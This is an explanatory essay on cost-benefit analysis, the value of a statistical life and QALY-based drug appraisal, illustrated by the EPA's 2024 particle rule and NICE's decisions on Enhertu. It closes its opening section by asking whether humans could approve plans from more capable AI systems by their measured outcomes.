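# Cost-benefit analysis, QALYs and the value of a statistical life as precedents for quantified approval

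## What does it mean to approve something by number?

Quantified approval means using a calculated score, compared with a rule or threshold, to decide or strongly guide whether an intervention goes ahead. Governments have done this for about ninety years, mostly in two ways. US agencies use cost-benefit analysis (CBA) for their major regulations, comparing all the gains and losses of an option in money, discounted to the present. Health systems such as England's judge new treatments by their cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY). A QALY is one year of life multiplied by a weight for the patient's health, and the cost per QALY is a treatment's extra cost divided by the extra QALYs it yields, both measured against the current alternative.

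### Two decisions

In 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lowered the limit on fine particles in outdoor air from a yearly average of 12 micrograms per cubic metre to 9. Robinson's *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution* reports that the agency expected the rule to avert 2,000 or more deaths in 2032 alone. Its central estimate of that year's cost was about $590 million, and it put the benefits at over $22 billion, or about $37 for every dollar spent. In many air-pollution rules, a substantial share of the benefit is the money value of averted deaths. Analysts calculate this using the value of a statistical life (VSL), the rate at which people trade money for small reductions in their own risk of death.

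That comparison was lopsided, but it could not legally decide the rule. The Supreme Court held in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) that the Clean Air Act forbids the EPA to consider costs when it sets air-quality standards of this kind. The agency compared costs and benefits because presidents have ordered agencies to do so. The results informed officials and the public, but by law the decision rested on health alone.

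The decision on the cancer drug Enhertu (trastuzumab deruxtecan) came much closer to depending on its score alone. Enhertu treats HER2-low advanced breast cancer, in which the tumour cells carry small amounts of the protein HER2. In the main trial, patients on the drug survived 6.4 months longer than patients on chemotherapy, according to pharmaphorum's *Surprise Enhertu rejection follows NICE process change*. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides what the National Health Service (NHS) in England should pay for, nevertheless refused it in July 2024. NICE's *Trastuzumab deruxtecan for treating HER2-low metastatic or unresectable breast cancer after chemotherapy* (2024) reports that the committee accepted that the drug prolonged life and would accept a cost of up to around £30,000 per QALY, but that the cost on its preferred assumptions was "considerably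 higher". The exact figure is confidential because the manufacturer's discount is confidential.

### Four steps

In every approval of this kind, analysts describe the options, predict the effects of each, value those effects, and apply a decision rule. It helps to keep these steps separate because a dispute over "the number" is usually about one of them. Evidence about survival, for example, doesn't help resolve a disagreement about how much survival is worth.

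How the options are described matters because a drug looks cheap or expensive depending on what it replaces. In the Enhertu trial, the comparison group received chemotherapy chosen by their doctors, and for 52% of them this was eribulin, which the NHS offers only later in treatment. The company therefore reran its analysis excluding over 30% of the trial's patients, to bring it closer to NHS practice. For some patients, a newer drug, sacituzumab govitecan, was also an alternative. No trial had compared it directly with Enhertu, and NICE's committee found the indirect comparisons too uncertain to use.

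Predicting a treatment's lifetime costs and health effects requires assumptions that go beyond the trial evidence. The trial had 557 patients, and those on Enhertu died at about 60% of the rate of those on chemotherapy. To estimate lifetime costs and health, the company built a model that moved imaginary patients through three states (stable disease, worsened disease, death) in three-week steps over thirty years. No trial lasts that long, so the modellers had to choose the shape of the survival curve after the data ran out. The company's choices gave a cost per QALY below £30,000. An independent assessment group used the same trial and got a figure substantially above that. Predictions for air pollution involve more steps. Robinson describes them as running from controls to emissions, from emissions to the air that people breathe, and from that air to their risk of illness and death.

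Valuing the effects means putting them on one scale, which is money in the air rule and QALYs in the drug appraisal. The Enhertu committee had to decide how good a month of life is once the cancer has begun to grow again, and this weight and the shape of the survival curve affected the result more than anything else. The committee also counted each QALY as 1.2, an allowance that NICE makes for severe conditions. It then applied NICE's decision rule, which normally treats £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY as an acceptable use of NHS money. It went to about the top of that range because the drug was innovative and patients had few alternatives. The usual rule in CBA is that benefits should exceed costs, or that officials should pick the option with the largest surplus.

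The later decision on Enhertu shows how much the outcome depends on the valuing and the rule. In September 2026 NICE recommended the drug for about 1,000 patients a year. The evidence was still the 2022 trial data, according to Arab News' *AstraZeneca-Daiichi breast cancer drug cleared for NHS use in England*, and nobody had learned in the previous two years that the drug worked better than the first committee believed. But pharmaphorum's *NICE finally backs Enhertu for HER2-low breast cancer* (2026) reports that NICE had changed its standard threshold in April, following a trade deal between Britain and the United States, and in August had adopted a new set of health weights that tends to favour drugs which lengthen life. The price may also have changed, but the companies did not disclose their terms, so one cannot say how much each change contributed.

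The EPA's practice changed in the opposite direction in January 2026, when the agency announced that it would stop putting a money value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone. It would count only the emissions until it was "confident enough in the modeling". The agency said that earlier analyses had relied on single estimates and understated the uncertainty. Robinson agrees that better methods would be welcome, but replies that leaving the benefits out in the meantime promotes a false sense that they are zero. The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026) likewise describes the agency as having in effect given these benefits no money value. Robinson's reply seems right. A wide range around $22 billion is a reason to report the range, and counting the costs while omitting the main benefit does not make the comparison more cautious.

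### The ideas behind the scores

A handful of economic ideas recur in all of this.

Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up to get a change. Someone who would pay up to £300 a year for a quieter street has a willingness to pay of £300 a year. Willingness to accept is the least a person would take to forgo a change or bear a loss. If the street were already quiet, the same resident might want at least £900 a year to let lorries through. Part of the gap arises because people's budgets limit what they can pay but not what they can ask. An analyst who chooses one measure over the other is also deciding, often without saying so, whether the resident already has a right to the quiet or has to buy it.

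Analysts add up the sums for individual residents to get a figure for the whole population, and the usual justification is the compensation test. The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed this test in 1939. Under it, a change is an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still gain. Suppose that a bypass is worth £10 million to drivers and does £6 million of harm to the villagers beside it. The drivers could pay the villagers £6 million and still be £4 million better off, so the bypass passes the test. The test does not require the drivers to pay, and critics have long asked why a payment that nobody makes should console the villagers. Defenders answer that, over many projects, most people gain from some and lose from others, and that taxes and benefits are a better way to help the poor than the routing of roads. This answer is fair when there are many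 projects and the losses are small, but it is poor when the same village loses every time, and it offers nothing to a person killed by a project.

Adding up sums of money also gives heavy weight to whatever the rich will pay for. Plain CBA counts every pound equally, but an extra pound does less for a person's welfare the richer they are, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. They commonly take the welfare value of an extra pound, for someone who consumes *c* a year, to be proportional to *c*^(−η), where the curvature parameter η sets how fast the value falls as *c* rises. If η is 1, an extra pound does ten times as much good for a person living on £10,000 as for one living on £100,000. If η is 2, it does a hundred times as much. Analysts can correct for these differences with distributional weights, which count gains to poorer people for more, but they then have to defend a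 value of η.

Discounting converts future sums into present ones. A benefit *B* that arrives in *t* years has a present value of *B*/(1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the yearly discount rate. One reason to discount is that money invested today grows. Another is diminishing marginal utility, since people in the future will probably be richer and extra money will mean less to them. The choice of rate makes a large difference over long periods. A benefit of $1,000 thirty years from now is worth $552 today at 2%, $412 at 3%, and $131 at 7%.

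The opportunity cost of spending money is what it would have achieved in its best alternative use. If a health service with a fixed budget spends £6 million on a drug at £60,000 per QALY, it gains 100 QALYs. If the same money would have bought 300 QALYs in clinics and operating theatres, at £20,000 each, approving the drug leaves patients as a whole 200 QALYs worse off. The patients who lose out don't know who they are, and nobody else can identify them. A threshold is meant to account for their losses when a drug is considered for approval.

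### Where the mandates came from

The American practice began with the Flood Control Act of 1936, in which Congress declared that the federal government should take part in flood-control works if the benefits, "to whomsoever they may accrue", exceeded the estimated costs. Engineers were to total the gains regardless of who received them, an idea that anticipated the compensation test of 1939. Dams and levees suited the method fairly well because their main products (dry fields, irrigation, electricity) already had prices or something close to them.

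Ronald Reagan extended the method from public works to regulation. His Executive Order 12291 of 1981 called on agencies to ensure that the benefits of their most significant rules would "outweigh" the costs. In 1993, Bill Clinton replaced it with Executive Order 12866, which requires the benefits to "justify" the costs, as The Regulatory Review notes. The softer wording leaves more room for benefits that no one has been able to price. Later presidents of both parties kept the requirement, and Donald Trump extended it to more agencies in 2025, according to Robinson.

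Agencies take their detailed instructions from Circular A-4, a manual that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) first issued in September 2003. Cordes (2026), one of eight invited peer reviewers of its revision, argues that by 2023 research on CBA had grown enough to justify a substantial update. OMB replaced the 2003 text in November 2023. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new version set a default discount rate of 2%, recommended distributional weighting, and told agencies to consider global effects. On 12 February 2025, OMB rescinded that version and reinstated the earlier one. OMB's list of memoranda showed no later one on A-4 in July 2026, so the 2003 version is still in force, with its standard rates of 3% and 7%. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) likewise restored the 1992 text of the companion circular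 on federal programmes. Compared with the 2% rate, the older A-4 rates reduce the present value of a benefit thirty years away by about a quarter at 3% and about three quarters at 7%, even if the forecast of the benefit is unchanged.

England adopted quantified approval later, through its health service. The government founded NICE in 1999, when local health authorities were making their own choices about new drugs and a patient's treatment could depend on their address. NICE was to make one judgement for everyone, based on clinical evidence and cost, and it came to assess cost in terms of QALYs. Unlike an American regulatory analysis, a NICE recommendation normally obliges the NHS to fund the treatment. Drug companies set their prices with this in mind. When NICE turned Enhertu down in 2024, it said publicly that "the fastest and only guaranteed way" to get such medicines to patients was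 for companies to offer a fair price.

### Approving what one cannot follow

NICE's committee needed to know how long patients on Enhertu lived, how well they lived, and what the drug cost. With that information, people who could never have designed the drug were able to refuse it and later accept it, without working out for themselves how it carries chemotherapy into a tumour cell. Some proposals for safer AI include a similar stage, called plan evaluation, in which humans and their tools judge a plan before anyone carries it out. The plans might come from systems more capable than the people judging them, and might concern an entire economy or way of life instead of one group of patients. If people cannot follow how such plans work, could they still approve them by measured outcomes?

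## How is a money value put on a reduced risk of death?

Suppose a city of 100,000 people could clean its air enough to cut each resident's risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. On average, one fewer resident would die, though nobody could say which one. If each resident would pay up to $117 for this reduction, the residents together would pay up to $11.7 million to avoid one expected death, so the value of a statistical life (VSL) there is $11.7 million. Dividing one resident's $117 by the change in risk, 0.00001, gives the same figure.

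The $11.7 million is not a price that the city's residents have put on a person's life. None of them has offered to die for that sum, and few could raise it to save themselves. HM Treasury, in *The Green Book 2026* (2026), its manual for appraising public spending, calls the British version the value of a prevented fatality and warns that it is "not the value of a life". It also tells officials not to use the figure in emergencies and rescues, where the people in danger can often be identified.

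Much American regulation depends on this number. *Value of Statistical Life*, an article that pools earlier reviews, cites an EPA finding that reduced mortality accounts for 85% of the monetised benefits of the Clean Air Act.

### From lost earnings to willingness to pay

Until the 1960s, economists commonly valued a death by the earnings lost, which put almost no value on the death of a pensioner. Thomas Schelling proposed an alternative in his 1968 essay *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*. He observed that the public will send money to save one sick little girl, but hardly reacts to news that underfunded hospitals will let slightly more people die. Most safety programmes, like hospital funding, slightly improve many people's odds of survival. Schelling argued that analysts should ask what that improvement is worth to the people who receive it.

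Expected utility theory turns this into a formula. Take a person with wealth *w* who has a probability *p* of dying this year. Let u_a(w) be the utility of that wealth if she lives, and u_d(w) its utility if she dies and leaves it to others. Her expected utility is

(1 − p) u_a(w) + p u_d(w)

A small cut in *p* raises this by u_a(w) − u_d(w) for each unit of risk removed. Giving up a little money lowers it by (1 − p) u_a'(w) + p u_d'(w) for each dollar, where the primes mark the utility of one extra dollar in each state. The most she would pay is the sum at which the gain and the loss cancel out, so her rate of exchange between money and risk is

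VSL = [u_a(w) − u_d(w)] / [(1 − p) u_a'(w) + p u_d'(w)]

Wealth raises the VSL in two ways. A richer person has more to lose by dying, provided that money does her more good alive than dead, and this increases the numerator. She also misses each dollar less, because of diminishing marginal utility, and this reduces the denominator. Suppose, for example, that she cares nothing about money after her death, and that her utility when alive is the logarithm of *w*/10,000, so that a life on $10,000 in total would be no better than death. When *p* is small, her VSL is then about *w* × ln(*w*/10,000), which is $4.6 million if she has $1 million and $10.6 million if she has $2 million. This utility function is invented, but the VSL rises with wealth under other utility functions too.

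The VSL also rises with the danger she already faces. If the same woman faced a 50% chance of death, money would be useless to her half the time, and her VSL would double. This is one reason people will spend almost everything on a rescue, and why a VSL based on everyday risks is a poor guide in such cases. The formula is a ratio of two slopes, so it holds only for small changes in risk.

### Estimates from wages

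One way to value a risk of death is to look at the extra pay people get for dangerous jobs. Joselow, writing in the New York Times in early 2026, gives the example of lumberjacks who get an extra $1,000 a year for work that kills one in 1,000 of them. A thousand lumberjacks together receive $1 million for one expected death, so the VSL is $1 million. This measures willingness to accept money for a added risk, not willingness to pay for a reduced one, but in theory the two should be nearly equal when the risk is small.

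Payslips don't list extra pay for dangerous work separately, so economists estimate it. In a hedonic wage study, they collect records on thousands of workers and fit an equation that relates each worker's pay to schooling, experience, occupation, region and the death rate in that kind of job. Suppose the workers earn $60,000 on average, and each extra yearly death per 100,000 workers is associated with 0.15% more pay, other things being equal. That is $90 for a risk of 1 in 100,000, which gives a VSL of $90 × 100,000, or $9 million.

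The 26 estimates on which the EPA relies range from $1.34 million to $30.23 million in 2022 dollars, according to its *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024). Of these, 21 are based on wages and five on surveys. The researchers Kniesner and Leeth got $1.3 million for the United States, $7.4 million for Australia and $17.0 million for Japan. The EPA fitted a Weibull distribution (a flexible curve for quantities that cannot be negative) to all 26 estimates and took its mean, $10.7 million. The distribution's standard deviation is $7.2 million.

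Dangerous jobs differ from safe ones in other ways, which can bias the estimate. If they are also dirty, noisy or exhausting, and the data don't record this, the equation counts pay for those conditions as pay for danger, and the VSL comes out too high. Unrecorded skills can bias it downwards. Workers who have them can earn more anywhere, and may give up some of that extra pay for a safer job, which makes safe jobs look well paid and the extra pay for danger look smaller than it is. Crude records of the risks workers face usually pull the estimate towards zero.

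The Center for Progressive Reform, a campaign group, objects that the studies look mostly at male-dominated blue-collar jobs. People who mind danger least are the most likely to take such jobs, and they may need less money to accept a risk than the asthmatic or elderly people whom an air pollution rule protects. Workers also choose their jobs in a way that people can't choose their local air. The EPA accepts that people value safety differently depending on whether a risk is voluntary and how much control they have over it, but says that researchers disagree about the direction and size of the effect.

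Selective publication is another source of bias. Researchers and journals tend to drop results that look like mistakes, such as a finding that workers accept lower pay for more dangerous jobs, so the average of the remaining estimates is too high. Viscusi (2017), in *Best Estimate Selection Bias in the Value of a Statistical Life*, found that this problem is worse in collections of each study's "best" estimate than in collections of every reported estimate, although reviewers had commonly treated the best estimates as the safer choice.

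*Value of Statistical Life* combines seven meta-analyses, each of which pooled many studies. Its central value is $8.0 million, with a 90% interval from $2.4 million to $14.0 million. This wide range matters more for some decisions than for others. The EPA's 2024 limit on fine particles had estimated benefits of about 37 times its costs. Even if averted deaths made up the whole benefit, a VSL of $2.4 million would still leave benefits of about eight times the costs. Under the same assumptions, a rule whose estimated benefits were only twice its costs would fail a cost-benefit test.

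### Estimates from surveys

The alternative is to ask people what they would pay, a method economists call contingent valuation. Surveys can cover any risk and people of any age, including those without jobs. But respondents do not actually pay, and they have to think about probabilities far smaller than those they are used to.

Krupnick and colleagues surveyed 930 people aged 40 to 75 in Hamilton, Ontario, for *Age, Health, and the Willingness to Pay for Mortality Risk Reductions* (2002). They showed respondents risks as coloured squares on a grid and asked what they would pay each year for a product that cut their chance of dying over the next ten years. The answers implied a VSL of about 3.8 million Canadian dollars when the cut was 1 in 1,000, but only about 1.2 million when it was 5 in 1,000. Respondents would pay only about 1.6 times as much for a reduction five times as large, although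 in theory they should pay nearly five times as much when the risks are this small.

This insensitivity is probably the most serious weakness of the surveys, since a researcher who asks about a smaller risk will tend to report a larger VSL. James Hammitt and John Graham found the same pattern in much of the literature they reviewed in 1999. Better visual aids help, and analysts can discard surveys whose answers don't respond to the size of the risk, but discarding them leaves a smaller and less typical set of respondents.

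In the work behind Britain's official figure, Carthy and colleagues (1999) first asked people how they would trade money against a non-fatal road injury, and then what risk of death they would accept to be rid of such an injury. If someone would pay £10,000 to avoid the injury and thinks it is a hundredth as bad as dying, their implied VSL is £1 million. Chaining the answers means respondents don't have to put a price on tiny risks, but it multiplies any error in one answer by any error in the other. The sample was also only 167 people.

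In the EPA's table, the five survey estimates average $6.2 million and the 21 wage estimates average $11.7 million. An agency that used only the survey estimates would value a given reduction in the risk of death about half as much as one that used only the wage estimates.

### The figures that governments use

Resources for the Future's *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life* traces the EPA's $10.7 million figure to a 1997 EPA study, which drew on 22 studies reviewed in a 1992 book by Viscusi. The agency has since adjusted the figure for inflation and income growth without adding new research. Joselow gives the current value as about $11.7 million, though in January 2026 the EPA stopped applying it to fine particles and ozone.

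The underlying studies date from 1974 to 1991, and the EPA concedes that they may reflect outdated attitudes to risk and income. Cropper, Joiner and Krupnick (2024), in *Revisiting EPA's Value per Statistical Life*, reviewed the American research published since then and concluded that there is enough to support a revision. The EPA has tried to revise its estimate. From 2004 to 2008, its air office used $5.5 million in 2000 dollars, the midpoint of a range whose lower and upper ends came from different meta-analyses, but that figure never went through scientific peer review. The EPA (2016) then proposed an updated meta-analysis, but it is keeping the old estimate until new guidance is ready, saying that a single peer-reviewed value best fits the advice it has received. Consistency has some value here, because an agency that could choose a new number for each rule could pick one that gave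 the result it wanted.

The US Department of Transportation uses a figure about a fifth higher than the one the federal government uses for air pollution. Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, in a table that took effect on 20 March 2026. The value for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the department raises it each year to account for growth in prices and real incomes.

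In Britain, the Treasury's manual refers officials to the Department for Transport for the figure. Transport Scotland's *Cost per casualty by severity for GB (£) at 2022 prices* puts the cost of a road death at £2,411,659, though its table labels the prices as 2023. Transport Scotland's breakdown for fatal collisions, which may injure several people, assigns about two thirds of the casualty costs to pain, grief and suffering, about a third to lost output, and a very small share to medical care. The figure therefore combines willingness to pay with the older method of counting earnings.

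At 2023 exchange rates, the British value was about $3.0 million, while the US Department of Transportation was using $13.2 million. Americans are richer than Britons, but by much less than a factor of four, so most of the gap probably comes from method. The British figure is based on a survey, and the American figures mainly on wages. Britain's Department for Transport has told Parliament that it is reviewing the British value with other departments.

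### Should a death count for less at 75?

In 2003 the EPA published two analyses of Clear Skies, a Bush administration proposal to cut pollution from power plants. The main one used $6.1 million for every death averted, according to an article from the Federalist Society. The alternative, which followed White House guidelines, used $3.7 million for people under 70 and $2.3 million for those over 70. The estimated benefits were $93 billion in the main analysis and $11 billion in the alternative. The public argument was about age, but the alternative analysis must have changed other assumptions too, because using $2.3 million for every death would still have left about $35 billion in benefits.

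Opponents called the difference a "senior death discount". Joselow recounts that AARP, which campaigns for older Americans, ran advertisements showing a woman with a "37 percent off!" tag hanging from her glasses. By early May the EPA's administrator, Christine Todd Whitman, had told a meeting in Baltimore that "EPA will not, I repeat, not, use age-adjusted analysis in decision making", according to Reason's *Cost of Living* (2003). The agency kept making the alternative calculations that the White House wanted, but the Los Angeles Times (2003) reports that Whitman promised they would not influence her decisions.

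The economists Robert Hahn and Scott Wallsten defended the discount with cases in which a government must choose between saving the young and saving the old. The Center for Effective Government's *Graham Advises Agencies on Valuing Lives of Seniors* answered that people expect regulators to protect both. That reply is inadequate, because money spent on complying with one rule is not available for another. If two rules cost the same, and one gives a thousand people forty more years of life while the other gives a thousand people two, it would be odd to call them equally good.

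But a VSL is meant to measure what people would pay, and the evidence gives little support for a drop of 37% at 70. Older people have fewer years to lose, but they often have more savings and less time to spend them, so theory alone can't show whether they would pay more or less. The research summarized by the EPA is also mixed. Some wage studies find that the VSL rises until middle age and then falls, some find no clear pattern, and others find that it keeps rising. The Ontario survey found a change only after 70, and a later survey found a 20% fall after 70 that was not statistically significant. The agency had taken its age adjustments from a single study published in 1985.

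Valuing years of life avoids a sudden drop at 70. An analyst divides the VSL by the remaining life expectancy to get a value per life year, then multiplies by the years a policy saves. With a VSL of $11.7 million and forty years left, each year is worth $292,500, and a person with ten years left gets $2.9 million. Discounting future years at 3% raises the value of each year to about $506,000 and the older person's total to $4.3 million. The method assumes that a year is worth the same at every age. The EPA does not recommend it, partly because some studies contradict that assumption. One found that older people value each remaining year more.

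*A Tale of the Tails* criticises arbitrary adjustments for both the old and the young, but accepts life-year values for small changes in life expectancy. This seems their best use. If a pollutant brings forward the deaths of very ill people by a few weeks, counting a full VSL for each death is hard to defend. John Graham, who ran the White House's regulatory office in 2003, said that the Food and Drug Administration routinely used a life-year method. The UK Treasury also supplies a life-year value, alongside the value of a prevented fatality.

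Graham later told Joselow that it might have been better to begin with a premium for children. The Consumer Product Safety Commission introduced one in April 2024, setting the value for under-18s at $26 million, twice the adult figure. Trumka, a member of the commission, defended the policy in moral terms in *New CPSC Guidance Will Double the Value We Place on Saving Children's Lives*, describing children as the nation's most valuable asset.

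The commission withdrew the guidance on 24 February 2026. In its notice in the Federal Register (2026), it said that the evidence came from only four surveys of groups such as parents in Milan and Orlando, and that about half of the surveys were done outside the United States. The surveys concerned deaths from illness, whereas the commission regulates products. Lisa Robinson, who had co-written the research behind the premium, had warned that it was unrealistic for the value to halve on a child's eighteenth birthday. These are good objections to the number, but they don't show that a single value for all ages is right. The commission defends the single value mainly because it is consistent with other agencies, and adds that it can still give priority to children openly, as a matter of policy.

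### One value for rich and poor

The formula implies that richer people have a higher VSL than poorer people, and studies comparing people on different incomes find the same. The EPA nevertheless uses one value for everyone alive at a given time. It does let that value rise as the nation grows richer, so it can value the same reduction in risk more highly for future Americans than for present ones. The EPA uses a range of assumptions about how strongly the VSL responds to income. If real incomes rose by 50%, a VSL of $10.7 million would rise to about $11.1 million under the lowest assumption and about $16 million under the highest.

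Analysts more often let the value vary with income between countries. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2026) estimates values for the World Health Organization's work on environmental and climate risks. Pega, Momen and colleagues say that because these values depend on income, analysts must also show how the costs and benefits fall on different populations.

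The usual defence of a single national value is that the state owes its citizens equal protection. With separate values, a regulator could find clean air worth buying for a rich suburb but too expensive for the poor one next to it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein replied in *Valuing Life* (2004) that a uniform value seems respectful to poorer people but can hurt them when they have to pay for the protection themselves.

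A rule that makes drinking water safer might cut everyone's risk of death by 1 in 100,000 and add $100 to every resident's bill. Half the residents are poor and would pay $50 for this reduction. The other half have four times the income and would pay $200. At the average VSL of $12.5 million, the reduction is valued at $125 per person, which is more than the $100 cost, so the rule passes. But each poor resident pays $100 for something worth $50 to them. If the water company's shareholders bore the cost instead, the poor residents would gain, and using a lower VSL for them would only deprive them of the safety improvement.

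A single VSL can equalize the benefits counted for rich and poor residents, as distributional weights do, but it leaves the costs unweighted. If an extra dollar does four times as much good for a poor resident as for a rich one, the poor resident's $50 benefit counts as $200, the same as the rich resident's. But the poor resident's $100 bill should then count as $400. For each pair of residents, the weighted benefits are $400 and the weighted costs are $500, so the rule fails.

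## How is a QALY calculated, and how does it decide which treatments are paid for?

A QALY calculation leaves money out until the end, unlike a calculation of the value of a statistical life. Analysts therefore don't have to price life directly, but they still have to decide how much worse a year in constant pain is than a year without pain.

### From a questionnaire to a weight

English appraisals usually start with the EQ-5D, a short questionnaire that can be used for almost any illness. Patients report how much trouble they have with mobility, self-care, usual activities such as work or housework, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The original 1990 version, the EQ-5D-3L, offers three answers in each area. The 2009 version, the EQ-5D-5L, offers five, so it can describe 5^5 = 3,125 states of health.

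Each health state is given a weight, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. Researchers find the weights by asking people what they would give up for better health.

A time trade-off measures how bad a health state is by how many years of life people would give up to avoid it. A respondent imagines living in the state for ten years and then dying. The interviewer offers a shorter life in full health instead, and varies its length until the respondent finds the two equally good. If eight years in full health are as good to her as ten in the impaired state, that state's weight is 8/10, or 0.8. More generally, if *x* years in full health are as good to her as *t* years in the state, its weight is *x*/*t*.

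Some states seem worse than death, so respondents would prefer even zero healthy years to ten years in them. For these states, the interviewer adds ten healthy years before the ten bad ones. A respondent who considers six healthy years as good as all twenty would give up four healthy years to avoid the ten bad ones, so the weight is (6 − 10)/10, or −0.4.

In a standard gamble, the respondent chooses between living in the impaired state for certain and taking a treatment that restores full health with probability *p* but otherwise kills her immediately. The weight is the value of *p* at which she finds the two options equally good. Under expected utility theory, the gamble is worth *p*, because full health counts as 1 and death as 0. But people are reluctant to risk death, and standard gambles usually produce higher weights than time trade-offs do. A woman who would give up two years in ten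 to be cured (a weight of 0.8) might accept no more than a 10% risk of death (a weight of 0.9). A cure would then gain her 0.2 QALYs a year by the first method and 0.1 by the second, so its cost per QALY would be twice as high by the second.

Britain uses the time trade-off. For the current British weights, Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2026, *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*) interviewed 1,200 adults across the four UK nations, mostly by video. They had each person value ten health states, covering 102 states in all, and used a statistical model to estimate weights for the rest.

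As NICE requires, the weights come from the general public, and most of the people surveyed were imagining illnesses they did not have. The usual justification is that the public pays for the health service and anyone may fall ill. But patients often rate their own condition less harshly than outsiders do, which matters a good deal to disabled critics of the QALY.

### New weights in 2026

Until August 2026, NICE used weights from interviews carried out in the early 1990s. Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Valuing health‐related quality of life*, had produced new weights for England from 996 respondents, but NICE turned them down after independent reviewers raised concerns about the data and the modelling. Patients kept filling in the newer questionnaire, and analysts converted their answers to the old scale.

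*NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), written for the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), reports that NICE confirmed the adoption of the new weights on 27 August 2026. In the consultation that spring, NICE's *The EQ-5D-5L* said the new weights would apply only to evaluations that began after the change. If NICE kept to that plan, committees will be using both the old and new weights for some time.

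The worst possible state has almost the same weight as before, −0.567 instead of −0.594. But NICE says that people are now less willing to give up years of life to avoid poor health, so many states between the extremes have higher weights. This raises the QALY gains from some drugs and lowers the gains from others. If a state's weight rises from 0.6 to 0.7, a drug that gives patients an extra year in that state gains 0.7 QALYs instead of 0.6, but a drug that lifts them from that state to full health for a year gains only 0.3 instead of 0.4.

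NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) recalculates 39 past decisions. The cost per QALY of cancer drugs fell by a median of 12%. It rose by a median of 59% for drugs that treat other conditions, such as migraine, psoriasis and ulcerative colitis, without lengthening life. The estimated health gains from these drugs shrank by a median of 37%, and dividing the same cost by 63% of the original benefit raises the cost per QALY by about 59%.

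The second group contained only 11 results, and NICE notes that most of its gains were very small, so a modest price cut could offset the change. NICE also attributes the shift to the new questionnaire and better interviewing, as well as to a change in what the public wants. Even so, 59% is a large change to come from the weights alone.

### From weights to a cost per QALY

Once each health state has a weight, the rest of the calculation is arithmetic. For example, patients on current care might live for four years in a state with a weight of 0.5, while a new treatment would give them six years at 0.75.

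| | Years | Weight | QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current care | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| New treatment | 6 | 0.75 | 4.5 |

The gain is 2.5 QALYs. Two added years at 0.75 contribute 1.5 of this, and the improvement in the four years that patients would have lived anyway contributes the other 1.0. If the treatment costs £80,000 more than current care, then

cost per QALY = extra cost / extra QALYs = £80,000 / 2.5 = £32,000

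That is above the £20,000 to £30,000 range that NICE used until 2026, but within the £25,000 to £35,000 range that replaced it. The comparison with current care is essential because dividing £80,000 by all 4.5 QALYs would give about £17,800 per QALY and credit the new treatment with health that patients already had.

In practice the treatment would look somewhat worse, because NICE normally discounts both costs and health gains at 3.5% a year. If the NHS pays the £80,000 at the start, and each year's gain counts from the beginning of that year, the 2.5 QALYs fall to about 2.24. The cost per QALY rises to about £35,800, just above the new range. Discounting puts treatments like this one at a disadvantage because the NHS pays immediately, while most of the benefit comes in the last two years.

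### What should the threshold represent?

NICE had never changed its standard range before the 2026 increase. Whether either the old or the new range is right depends on what a threshold is for.

With a fixed budget, the threshold should match the opportunity cost of a new treatment, which is the health the NHS could have produced with the same money. The NHS normally has three months to find that money after NICE recommends a drug. NICE (2026) allows more time, normally up to three years, if a medicine is likely to add over £40 million a year to NHS spending and price negotiations fail to reduce that cost.

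NICE chose its original range without measuring the opportunity cost. Karl Claxton and colleagues at the University of York estimated it in *Methods for the estimation of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence cost-effectiveness threshold* (2015). Local health authorities spent different amounts on cancer, heart disease and other conditions, partly for reasons unrelated to how ill their residents were. The York team used these differences to estimate how many deaths extra spending prevented, then converted the prevented deaths into years of life gained and those years into QALYs. Their central estimate was £12,936 per QALY for spending in 2008, with an 89% probability that the true figure was below £20,000.

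The last step is the weakest, because death rates don't show what spending does for conditions such as arthritis or depression. The team assumed that spending reduces the burden of illness roughly in proportion to its effect on mortality. Economists at the Office of Health Economics (OHE), a research body founded by the drug industry, criticised this assumption when it appeared in an early version of the work. Later York research nevertheless produced broadly similar estimates. James Lomas, Stephen Martin and Karl Claxton (2019), in *Estimating the Marginal Productivity of the English National Health Service from 2003 to 2012*, estimated that an extra QALY cost between £5,000 and £15,000 over that period.

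Adjusted for general inflation, the 2015 estimate is roughly £20,000 per QALY today, which is still below the bottom of the new range. At that rate, the £80,000 treatment gives its patients 2.5 QALYs, while other patients lose four.

In *Population-health impact of new drugs recommended by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence in England during 2000–20* (2025), Huseyin Naci and colleagues made a similar calculation for two decades of NICE decisions. They estimated that the new drugs gained about 3.75 million QALYs, and that spending the same money on existing services would have gained about 5 million. The second figure depends on the York method, but even if existing services were a quarter less productive than that method estimates, the drugs would only have broken even.

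The 2022 edition of the Treasury's Green Book values a QALY at £70,000, based on what people would pay for a year of good health. If the NHS can produce a QALY for £20,000, that difference is a good argument for a larger health budget. It doesn't justify a £70,000 threshold for drugs bought from the existing budget, because each purchase at that price would displace more health than it gained.

OHE's *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold* argues that the threshold should reflect public priorities beyond health, including innovation and economic growth. Those benefits may be real, but ministers who want the NHS to pay for them should estimate them and compare them with the care that patients lose. OHE itself asks whether any evidence supported the new range.

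### Where NICE departs from a plain count

Simply counting QALYs treats each one as equally valuable, whoever receives it. NICE has never fully done this. *NICE's new methods* describes how committees used to exceed the normal range in individual special cases, and how NICE later turned many of these exceptions into standard multipliers, which in effect raise the threshold for some treatments.

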